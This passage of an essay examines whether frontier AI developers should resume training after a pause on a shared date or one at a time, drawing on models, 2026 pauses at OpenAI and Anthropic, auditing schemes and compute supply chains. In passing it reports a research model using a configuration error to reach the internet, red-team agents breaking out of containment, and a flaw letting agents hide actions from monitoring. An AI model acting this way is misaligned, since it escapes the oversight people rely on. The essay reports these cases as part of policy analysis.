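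The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with the 75 percent risk, the number of companies, and the 40 percent risk under safety rules, which determines how useful safety research is. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and the growth of compute, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model can therefore show how much slower developers would agree to go if these numbers were right, but not that competition is what makes real developers fast.

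The size of the benefit depends heavily on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the 50 percent share. The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. Including patients waiting for new medicines would favor a faster pace, and including everyone else a catastrophe would harm would favor a slower one.

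### When only one developer holds back

Gan also compares one developer limiting itself with the same limit applied to all three. Without a limit, all three spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and the risk is 75 percent.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' share when only one developer accepts the limit | Risk when only one accepts it | Risk when all accept it | Share of the common rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
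|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan correctly concludes that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But one developer out of three achieves a little under a third of the benefit, about what one might expect. A fall from 75 to 57 percent would also matter a great deal if it were real.

When one developer holds back, its rivals slow down somewhat rather than speeding up to exploit its restraint, and they hardly react to small changes near the starting point. This gives only limited support to the idea that the first restart forces the others to follow. In the model, developers race mainly because they benefit from racing, whatever the others do. A common rule is still the remedy, because each developer would break a voluntary pledge even if nobody else had broken it first.

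The model starts all developers at the same moment, so it does not test staggered restarts directly. However, its formula for the prize suggests that a three-month head start would raise one developer's chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent, if the others matched its speed from then on. That is enough to tempt a developer to restart early, but it is hardly a decisive advantage.

Gan's results on publication are more encouraging for Plan A. If every developer published all its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and developers would choose the same slow pace that a common rule would impose. In practice, some would publish late or keep research private, and foreign rivals would read the published findings. Plan A tries to address these problems by putting inspectors in the data centers and bringing China into the agreement.

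### The White House Accord: a common commitment with no speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows what a common commitment looks like when it leaves out speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company promises four layers of checks:

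- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The accord has no penalties and does not address how fast anyone may develop AI.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Making it law would not change that. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, even though the developers respond by racing harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research. Adding a common rule would lower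 the risk to 4 percent.

Gan treats this as evidence of how little audits can do, but a fall of 21 points is slightly more than one developer achieves by stopping almost completely. The bigger weakness is that the accord doesn't require anyone to spend 25 percent, or any other amount, on safety. If developers ended a pause on these terms, they would resume together under audit, but without a common rule, and then race.

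### Does a common rule protect whoever is ahead?

The main objection to a common rule is that it keeps developers in their current order. A follower that agrees to move at the leader's pace stays behind, and a startup may never get the chance to become even a follower.

Whether followers catch up depends on what the rule limits. If every developer may spend the same percentage of its compute on capability research, the company with the most chips still does the most research, and the developers stay in the same order. If the rule sets a ceiling on capability instead, the leader has to stop there while followers continue until they reach it, and under Plan A they can read the leader's research in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten therefore expects China to sign, because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

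This reply is much better for followers than for the leader. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, but accept it because they think racing is worse. The AI Futures Project adds that the lead is less secure than it looks, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state. Racing ahead might therefore give China the same capabilities soon afterwards.

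Advocates tell people who worry about incumbents that a race concentrates power far more than a common rule would. Scher and colleagues think that if a private company builds superintelligence on the current path, between one and ten people might control it. Plan A aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project also sees one advantage in compute limits over risk assessments, which is that a government can't easily punish a company it dislikes with a limit that applies equally to all frontier companies.

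I think the reply about startups is the weakest of these. Published research would help a newcomer, but under Plan A the newcomer would still need chips in a licensed data center, and governments would control the licenses.

Competition law is a further difficulty. The White House Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns. Gan wants regulators to treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A common rule would leave more compute for customers at each level of capability, but they would wait longer for better AI. The model does not include prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off.

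## The case for letting each developer restart when it is ready

Competition law would also make it awkward for developers to vote on a date for resuming. Without a shared date, each developer could restart training once its own safeguards are good enough, whether or not its rivals are ready. The developers might still agree on the standard beforehand and have an outsider apply it, which would make the restart joint but staggered. If each developer instead judges its own safeguards, the restarts are unilateral, and many of the objections to separate dates are objections to this self-judgment.

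Suppose three developers pause together and finish the necessary safety work after four, six and ten months. If everyone waits for the slowest, the other two lose a combined ten months of training after they are ready. If everyone resumes after six months, the slowest starts four months before it is ready. Unless all the developers finish at the same time, any shared date makes some of them wait after they are ready, lets some start before they are ready, or does both.

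A shared date also gives developers little reason to prepare. A company that finishes early gains nothing, and a company that has done no safety work restarts on the same day as the rest. If the date depends on readiness, a company can gain months of training by improving its security, so it has a reason to put its best engineers on that work. Unfortunately, it has just as much reason to look ready when it isn't.

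### A pause that starts with a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out an early and detailed version of the idea. They proposed that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. A pause would begin when a model fails a set of these tests, and a new one would begin each time another model fails. A general moratorium, by contrast, starts on a given date regardless of what anyone's models can do.

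The developer of the failed model stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research. When other developers learn of the failure, they do the same with their own similar models. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as similar, which could depend on a model's architecture, size, training data or compute. A developer whose models were different enough could presumably carry on, so even the start of the pause might not affect everyone equally.

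During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause. The model might then have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. They don't propose a value for either threshold.

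They also don't say outright whether the safety threshold applies to each developer separately or to all of them at once. Much depends on who decides that the threshold has been reached, which differs between the four versions of their scheme.

| Version | Who decides that work can resume | What this implies for restart dates |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing, under public pressure | Each developer | Different dates |
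| Contract among developers | The developers collectively | Probably a shared date, though they could agree on a sequence |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | Either, since the auditor could clear developers one at a time |
| Legal requirement | A regulator, advised by the auditor | Either, for the same reason |

If developers decide individually when to resume, Alaga and Schuett expect the others to want to resume before the one whose model failed. That makes sense, because the others may have less to fix. But the first model to fail will often be the most capable one, so the leader could be the last to restart because it tested its model and reported the danger. Developers that are behind could exploit this. Alaga and Schuett warn that if auditors used different tests, such a developer might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

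They like the voluntary version least and think a single auditor comes close to the best compromise between what society needs and what developers would accept. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract with one another. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars in revenue and weaken its market position.

Developers might be more willing to join a pause if each could restart by meeting a standard, because the length of its pause would then depend mostly on its own progress rather than on that of the slowest member. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI developers. Making it easy to leave also makes the pause less valuable to those who stay in it, especially if a withdrawal clause lets a party leave without meeting any standard.

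### OpenAI stops for eleven days

No developer has restarted under such a scheme. When OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026, each set its own terms for resuming.

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed this to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's rules. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1.

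Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of the restricted environments meant to contain them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also barred internet access during frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company then resumed reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and internal use of its strongest models.

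Before work resumed, OpenAI had to repair the flaws it had found and cut off internet access. It appears to have judged for itself when it had done enough, since neither news report mentions outside approval.

Some outside evidence suggests that the testing was serious. The testing found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's developers published a record of it and released updated versions.

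Other evidence is less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed, BNN Bloomberg reported.

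Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal test, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI said it was still building toward full safety cases, so its own restart presumably relied on something less.

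OpenAI's published rules, which predate the pause, also leave such decisions inside the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees those decisions, but the *Preparedness Framework* lets the leadership reject the safety group's advice.

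### Anthropic sets a date that can move

Anthropic delayed one model's pretraining without an accident prompting it to. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

January is the earliest date for Anthropic's pretraining, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will postpone it further if needed. This is close to the ideal of restarting when ready, because the date depends on the work. But Anthropic set the standard and will decide whether it has met it, and the announcement of the delay, which StanislavKrym quotes, gives no test that an outsider could apply. Anthropic has begun working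 with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei proposes that they assess and verify the company's safeguards, which would not in itself let them veto a restart.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead.

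Even if Anthropic's delay is genuine, it may not slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is probably so low mainly because Anthropic delayed a pretraining run without stopping its research. Researchers can keep looking for better methods, and the next model benefits from what they find.

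Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies are so close together. His claim is about competitive position, so it can be true even if the delay does little to postpone danger. He may overstate the sacrifice, since a company that keeps doing research while it waits loses less than six weeks of progress.

### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

Besides fearing that authoritarian states would get ahead, Amodei opposes a pause because the benefits of AI are great and he believes developers can make it safe. If Anthropic ever came to doubt that last point, he writes, it would stop. The first of his two essays on pacing proposed three steps:

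- companies admit embedded evaluators
- democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development
- the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls

None of this requires companies to restart on the same day. Amodei argues that a careful company improves the others by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. By the same logic, a developer that met a high standard and restarted first would show the others that safety work benefits the company that does it.

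In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that developers need a lead to take costly precautions, such as more monitoring during training. If today's leaders paused, Decker argues, trailing companies would catch up and companies would take more risks. Decker is arguing against a unilateral stop, but the argument also counts against separate restarts. A developer with unusually high standards will tend to restart late, and it may lose the lead that allowed it to have those standards.

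Lifland disagrees with Amodei about stopping. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In its view, the United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. Even then, the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

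In a restart of that kind, the United States would resume training because it saw no better option, whether or not any company was ready. The AI Futures Project would want the United States to hold companies back as far as the competition allowed.

As for the fear of falling behind, the AI Futures Project points out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

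The main disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown within one country can't be enough. If he is right, no developer will be ready for years, and a rule letting each one restart when ready would, if honestly applied, keep them all stopped. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. If Amodei is right, American developers could finish their safety work one by one and resume while still ahead.

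### Approving one model at a time

A government could make restarts depend on readiness without setting a date for ending the pause. Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law that would do much of this. In the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.

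Under such a law, each developer would submit its assessment when it was ready to train. Two developers that applied on the same day might get answers months apart, because the assessments cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies differ in all three. A company might get permission to train one model but not another. The law's design would stagger restarts, and no developer would decide alone whether to restart.

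Letting each developer restart when it is ready would suit people who dislike a pause that ends all at once. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He finds it more sensible to go faster when security and resilience are good and slower when institutions can't keep up. A regulator that approves models individually could adjust the speed by approving more or fewer of them.

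But the regulator would also decide who restarts first. If it had too few evaluators, applicants would queue, and a place near the front could be worth a lot of money. A company with a large staff to prepare its application might get ahead of a safer one. Lifland expects disputed judgments under any procedure, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. An American regulator would have no control over when Chinese developers resumed.

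### Can a developer be trusted to judge its own readiness?

A developer that judges its own readiness is under pressure to find itself ready. Every week of waiting costs it money and may let competitors get ahead, while other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers would, intentionally or not, run their tests in ways that kept their models below the danger threshold. Developers would face the same temptation when running the tests for ending a pause.

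Companies also judge readiness by different rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' published policies and finds that they share some features, including conditions for halting development, but that each developer takes its own approach to managing risk. Two developers could therefore both honestly say they are ready and mean quite different things.

A company can also change its internal checks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, which is a reason not to rely on internal checks alone.

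The events of 2026 count a little in the companies' favor, since both accepted a delay that no regulator had imposed, but the delays were short. OpenAI may have ended its pause after eleven days because it had fixed the problem quickly or because it was in a hurry. The evidence would be stronger if a developer announced a standard, failed to meet it and kept waiting while its rivals trained. Anthropic may provide such a case if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

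Legal liability might counteract some of the pressure. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only from harms that it and the courts would survive. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If so, a company could honestly meet its own standard and still restart too soon.

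Having a single outside auditor decide when each developer is ready would answer much of this objection without requiring a shared restart date. Every developer would face the same tests and thresholds, and Alaga and Schuett expect outside evaluations to be less biased than internal ones.

An auditor may still not be enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. So auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval". Stopping only when a model looks dangerous may also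 be too late.

If Westover is right, a shared restart date doesn't solve the problem, because whoever chooses it would have to know when every model is safe, and they can't tell whether even one is. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to limit the compute companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than safety, although somebody would still have to decide when to raise the limit.

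Separate restart dates do make an auditor's job harder in one respect. Once the first developer has permission to train, any developer the auditor refuses falls further behind and can point to a rival that is already training. The auditor will find it harder to refuse the third applicant than the first, even if the third is the least safe.

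## Whether developers depend on one another or compete for the same inputs

When one developer restarts first, those still waiting may lose ground to it, but they may also benefit. In the Japanese simulations, prefectures gained when a close trading partner reopened, because they bought from and sold to each other. If AI developers supply one another in a similar way, a developer will make less progress restarting alone than alongside others, which favors restarting together. But if they compete for the same chips, customers and staff, a developer will do best while its rivals are still paused.

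We can tell whether developer A depends on developer B or competes with it by asking whether A's restart yields more or less progress if B stays paused. If it yields less, B supplies something A needs, and A's relative recovery with B is above 1, as in Japan. If it yields more, the two compete. For example, if A gains 10 points on a capability index by restarting alone but only 9 when B restarts too, because they bid against each other for chips, A's relative recovery is 0.9.

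A lockdown cut the output of nearly every firm in a prefecture, whereas a pause on training leaves much of a developer's work running. This difference affects every link, because A can still buy most of what it bought from B before the pause. A loses only the new models and methods that B's training would have produced.

### Who supplies compute to whom

Frontier developers mostly use chips designed by Nvidia, Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the time. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

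| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Where its compute comes from | Which rivals it rents to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 4 million, with slightly under half for Google DeepMind | Its own data centers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Meta | Up to 2.3 million, shared with its advertising and content systems | Its own data centers, plus Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | – |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others | – |
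| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, SpaceX | – |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its own data centers | Anthropic |

Some developers supply their rivals with compute. Anthropic, which trains some of the strongest models, rents it from Google, the developer of Gemini, and SpaceX, the developer of Grok. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, competitors, investors and customers all at once. It warns that these companies could put their own compute needs first and may learn things about its business that would help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

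SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II, a Memphis data center, while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

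Rival developers trade with each other, as prefectures do, but they sell computing time, and a pause on training doesn't reduce its supply. If Google stopped training Gemini tomorrow, it could still rent TPUs to Anthropic, and it would probably have more to spare.

### What happens to a paused developer's chips

A paused developer can use its chips to serve customers, leave them idle, or let someone else have them. A developer that restarts alone gains capacity only in the last case.

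Developers would have a lot of compute to redirect, and serving customers is the obvious use for it. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the accounts of one frontier developer, evidently Anthropic, and finds that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers. If all of that went to customers, they would get at least 3.7 times as much compute. The actual increase would be smaller, because some of the 73 percent pays for safety research and internal work that a pause might allow.

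Customers might use that much compute, but the paused developer would probably have to cut its prices. Anthropic's prospectus calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic already gives customers some priority by scheduling training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But the prospectus also warns that infrastructure leased for one purpose may suit another poorly. Demand at today's prices may also be too low to fill several times today's capacity.

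A lone restarter would have to take chips away from customers in order to train, while its paused rivals would have more chips for customers than ever. It might lose business for several months before a better model wins it back. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like.

Idle chips help nobody, and the developer still has to pay for them. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity even if it doesn't use the capacity, although it pays only as the companies deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in May that "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*,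 2026). A developer with commitments this large will look hard for another use for its chips before it switches any off.

Developers can realistically give up capacity when their contracts are short. According to the amended prospectus, either side can end the SpaceX rentals on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects this to be the first capacity Anthropic would drop, because it is expensive and easy to leave. If Anthropic stayed paused after the initial periods end and SpaceX resumed training, SpaceX could take back the first Colossus, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. If both companies resumed, Anthropic would want to keep those chips and SpaceX might want them back. SpaceX therefore has more to gain from restarting while Anthropic is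 paused, which is the reverse of the Japanese result.

However, the 90-day notice period is about as long as the three-month stagger considered earlier, so a restarter that gave notice on its first day would get the chips just as its rivals resumed training. xAI also plans to expand Colossus II to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the older site will matter less to it.

A developer that restarted alone could gain sooner through the short-term rental market. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. If one of them stopped bidding, the other could rent chips for less. The savings might be considerable, since Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and says such compute costs significantly more than its long-term supply.

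Still, one rival's absence wouldn't change the market much now. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI expects these shares to grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. By then, either could expand quickly only by getting chips that the other would otherwise have used. Restarting first might therefore be a much bigger advantage after a pause in 2030 than after one in 2027.

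### When suppliers lose their orders

In Japan, the prefectures that recovered worst on their own were those far upstream in supply chains, whose customers in other prefectures had stopped ordering. Chip makers and cloud companies supply AI developers, so although they don't pause themselves, they could suffer in the same way if only some developers resumed training.

Suppliers of computing power would probably lose little during a pause of a few months. Anthropic would keep paying the three big cloud companies, and many of the chips would still be used for inference. The largest buyers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, preorder Nvidia's chips, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), so the orders for the coming months are already in place.

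A longer pause would be more dangerous for suppliers that depend on one customer or on debt. In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a news report identifying that customer as Anthropic. Of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, about $214 billion depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as securing financing, or falls under agreements that can be terminated. Nearly all of it would come due after September 2027. Several of these suppliers borrow to build their data centers, and a lender may not want to finance a data center whose main tenant has stopped training.

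Opinions differ on how fragile this financing already is. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted that many small cloud providers would fail. Musk sells compute himself, so he may welcome his competitors' troubles. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) studied how Anthropic pays for its expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, but did not study the effects of a pause.

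If suppliers did cut back, every developer would depend on the others' orders. A developer that restarted alone would find plenty of cheap chips in the first few months, but a year or two later it would find fewer new data centers than it had counted on. This is the closest match to the Japanese result, although it would take much longer to appear. Stockpiles would also give less protection. Inoue and colleagues assumed that goods stored before a lockdown keep their full value until it ends, but developers can't store chip time, and stored chips lose value as better ones come out.

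### Which developers could restart alone

Prefectures that traded little with the industrial hubs recovered best by themselves. Google is the nearest equivalent among developers because it designs its own chips and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google DeepMind uses less than half of that compute, so Google could train more without getting capacity from another company. While Anthropic stayed paused, it would still owe Google payments under their agreements, which total at least $121.3 billion over their life, and this money would help pay for Google's restart.

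Google is partly tied to others because it has promised them a lot of computing capacity and can't simply take it back. But its obligations are mostly to customers, which makes it less vulnerable than a developer that relies on suppliers.

Inoue and colleagues suggest that a region can protect itself from closures elsewhere by developing a full set of industries of its own, or by having its firms buy from suppliers in many different places. Anthropic is trying both. Its software assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies, and in July it agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026)). It has also begun leasing dedicated data centers, which outside partners will run, for $125.2 billion over five years.

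Anthropic uses several suppliers partly because compute is scarce. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for capacity after demand for its coding products surprised it.

Self-sufficiency matters for a different reason in an AI pause than it did in Japan. An isolated prefecture did well because its suppliers were open. During an AI pause every developer's suppliers are open, so even a developer that rents its chips can restart alone. The greater risk to that developer is that a supplier that is also a rival restarts at the same time and wants the chips for itself. Considering only the supply of chips, Anthropic may do better restarting without Google than with it.

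### What a follower can copy

Developers' use of one another's ideas resembles the dependence found in Japan more closely than their use of compute does. A follower learns from a leader by reading published research, hiring people who know how the leader works, and sometimes stealing code or model weights. It can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model a large number of questions, keeping the good answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation requires access to the leader's model but not to its weights, and a paused leader that is still serving customers continues to provide that access.

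Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens to copying when the leader stops. The follower's speed has two parts:

*follower's monthly progress* = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, and δ is the share of the capability gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Suppose the leader is paused, the follower is 100 points behind, and δ is a tenth, close to the value Gan uses. From copying alone, the follower gains 10 points in the first month, 9 in the second and fewer than 4 in the tenth, because less is left to copy. After ten months it has gained 65 points. If the leader had kept moving and stayed 100 points ahead, the follower would have gained 100. Copying therefore gives the follower a relative recovery with the leader of about 1.5 (100 divided by 65), far more than the few percent typical in Japan.

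Including the follower's own research would lower the ratio, by an amount that depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from that research. In Gan's calibration, most of the progress comes from diffusion at first, but that share is derived from assumed lead and catch-up times and has not been observed. It is much more certain that the follower has to rely more on its own research as it gets closer to a frozen leader, because it cannot copy a model that nobody has built.

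A follower may still prefer not to wait for the leader. In the example, it makes less progress by restarting alone than by restarting with the leader, but it closes 65 points of the gap instead of none. Relative recovery measures progress but not competitive position, so a follower that cares mostly about position will restart alone even when its relative recovery is well above 1.

In Gan's equation, by contrast, the leader gains nothing from the follower, so it loses nothing by restarting while the follower is paused. This is slightly too strong, since followers also publish useful methods, but a leader surely learns less from followers than they learn from it.

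When a leader restarts first, part of its progress reaches those who are still paused. A strict pause would forbid distillation, which is a form of training, but a paused follower could still collect answers from the leader's new model and train on them later, just as companies might store data before a pause. Because the leader would be further ahead by then, the follower would have more to copy once it resumed. The leader can limit this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would give up the revenue they would bring in.

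Paused developers have more people and compute to spare for safety research. If they publish the results, as the AI Futures Project would require, a developer that has restarted can use them. A longer pause by one developer would then make another's restart safer without making it faster. It is hard to say how much safer, because a method developed on a paused company's older models may not work on the restarted developer's new one.

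### Would researchers leave a paused developer?

A developer that can train may have an advantage in hiring over one that is still paused. When Meta was rebuilding its AI group in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the group "industry-leading levels of compute", as Epoch AI recounts. The promise suggests that Meta, at least, thought researchers choose employers partly by how many chips they can use. A paused developer may have just as many chips, but its researchers can't use them to train a stronger model.

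Caution can also attract people, as Amodei says it has at Anthropic. He has an interest in saying so, and he is describing people who chose a company that was training at full speed. They might feel differently about one that had stopped while its rivals continued. Many employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing was a much smaller sacrifice than staying for a year at a company that was falling behind would be.

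Paused developers can also give their researchers other work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment during its training delay. This shows that a company can reassign staff on this scale, but the delay is too recent and short to show whether they will stay.

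The people who left paused companies would most likely be those keenest to build stronger models, so the company that restarted would gain capability researchers and the paused companies would keep more of their safety researchers. Departing staff would also take whatever they had worked out during the pause, so ideas would spread through hiring too. As far as talent is concerned, A's restart yields more if B stays paused.

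The effect should be small over three months, because people need time to decide, resign and become productive in a new job, but it could be large over two years. It would also be larger between companies in the same city than between companies in the United States and China, since moving abroad is a bigger step than changing employers.

### The links compared

For a leader with enough chips, hardly any of the links between developers make restarting alone less productive in the short run, and competition for compute and staff makes it slightly more productive. A follower that restarts while the leader is frozen gives up some progress but improves its competitive position. The lockdown result therefore applies mainly to followers, and to everyone if a pause lasts long enough to damage suppliers. This only weakly supports a shared restart date. It also gives developers a reason to restart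 first, which advocates of a joint restart can cite as an argument for binding rules.

| Link | Direction | Effect on a lone restarter | Effect on those still paused | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | Developers compete, although some also rent to one another | Cheaper chips soon, and more of them once contracts allow | They may lose rented capacity if its owner restarts | Fair: filings document the contracts, but nobody has seen how companies would use them in a pause |
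| Future data centers and chips | Developers depend on one another's orders | Less new capacity after a long pause | The same shortage when they resume | Weak: suppliers' debts and conditional contracts suggest it |
| Customers | Developers compete | Possible losses at first, gains once it has a better model | More compute to serve customers, then pressure from the better model | Weak: mostly inference from how companies divide their compute |
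| Models and methods | Followers depend on the leader | A follower slows as it nears a frozen leader; a leader loses little | Followers have more to copy later; a paused leader loses its lead | Good on direction, poor on size |
| Safety research | The restarter depends on those still paused, if they publish | A safer restart, though not a faster one | Little direct effect | Weak: the methods may not transfer to newer models |
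| Staff | Developers compete | More capability researchers, with their ideas | Departures, mainly from capability research | Weak: anecdotes about hiring |

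## What a gap between restart dates costs

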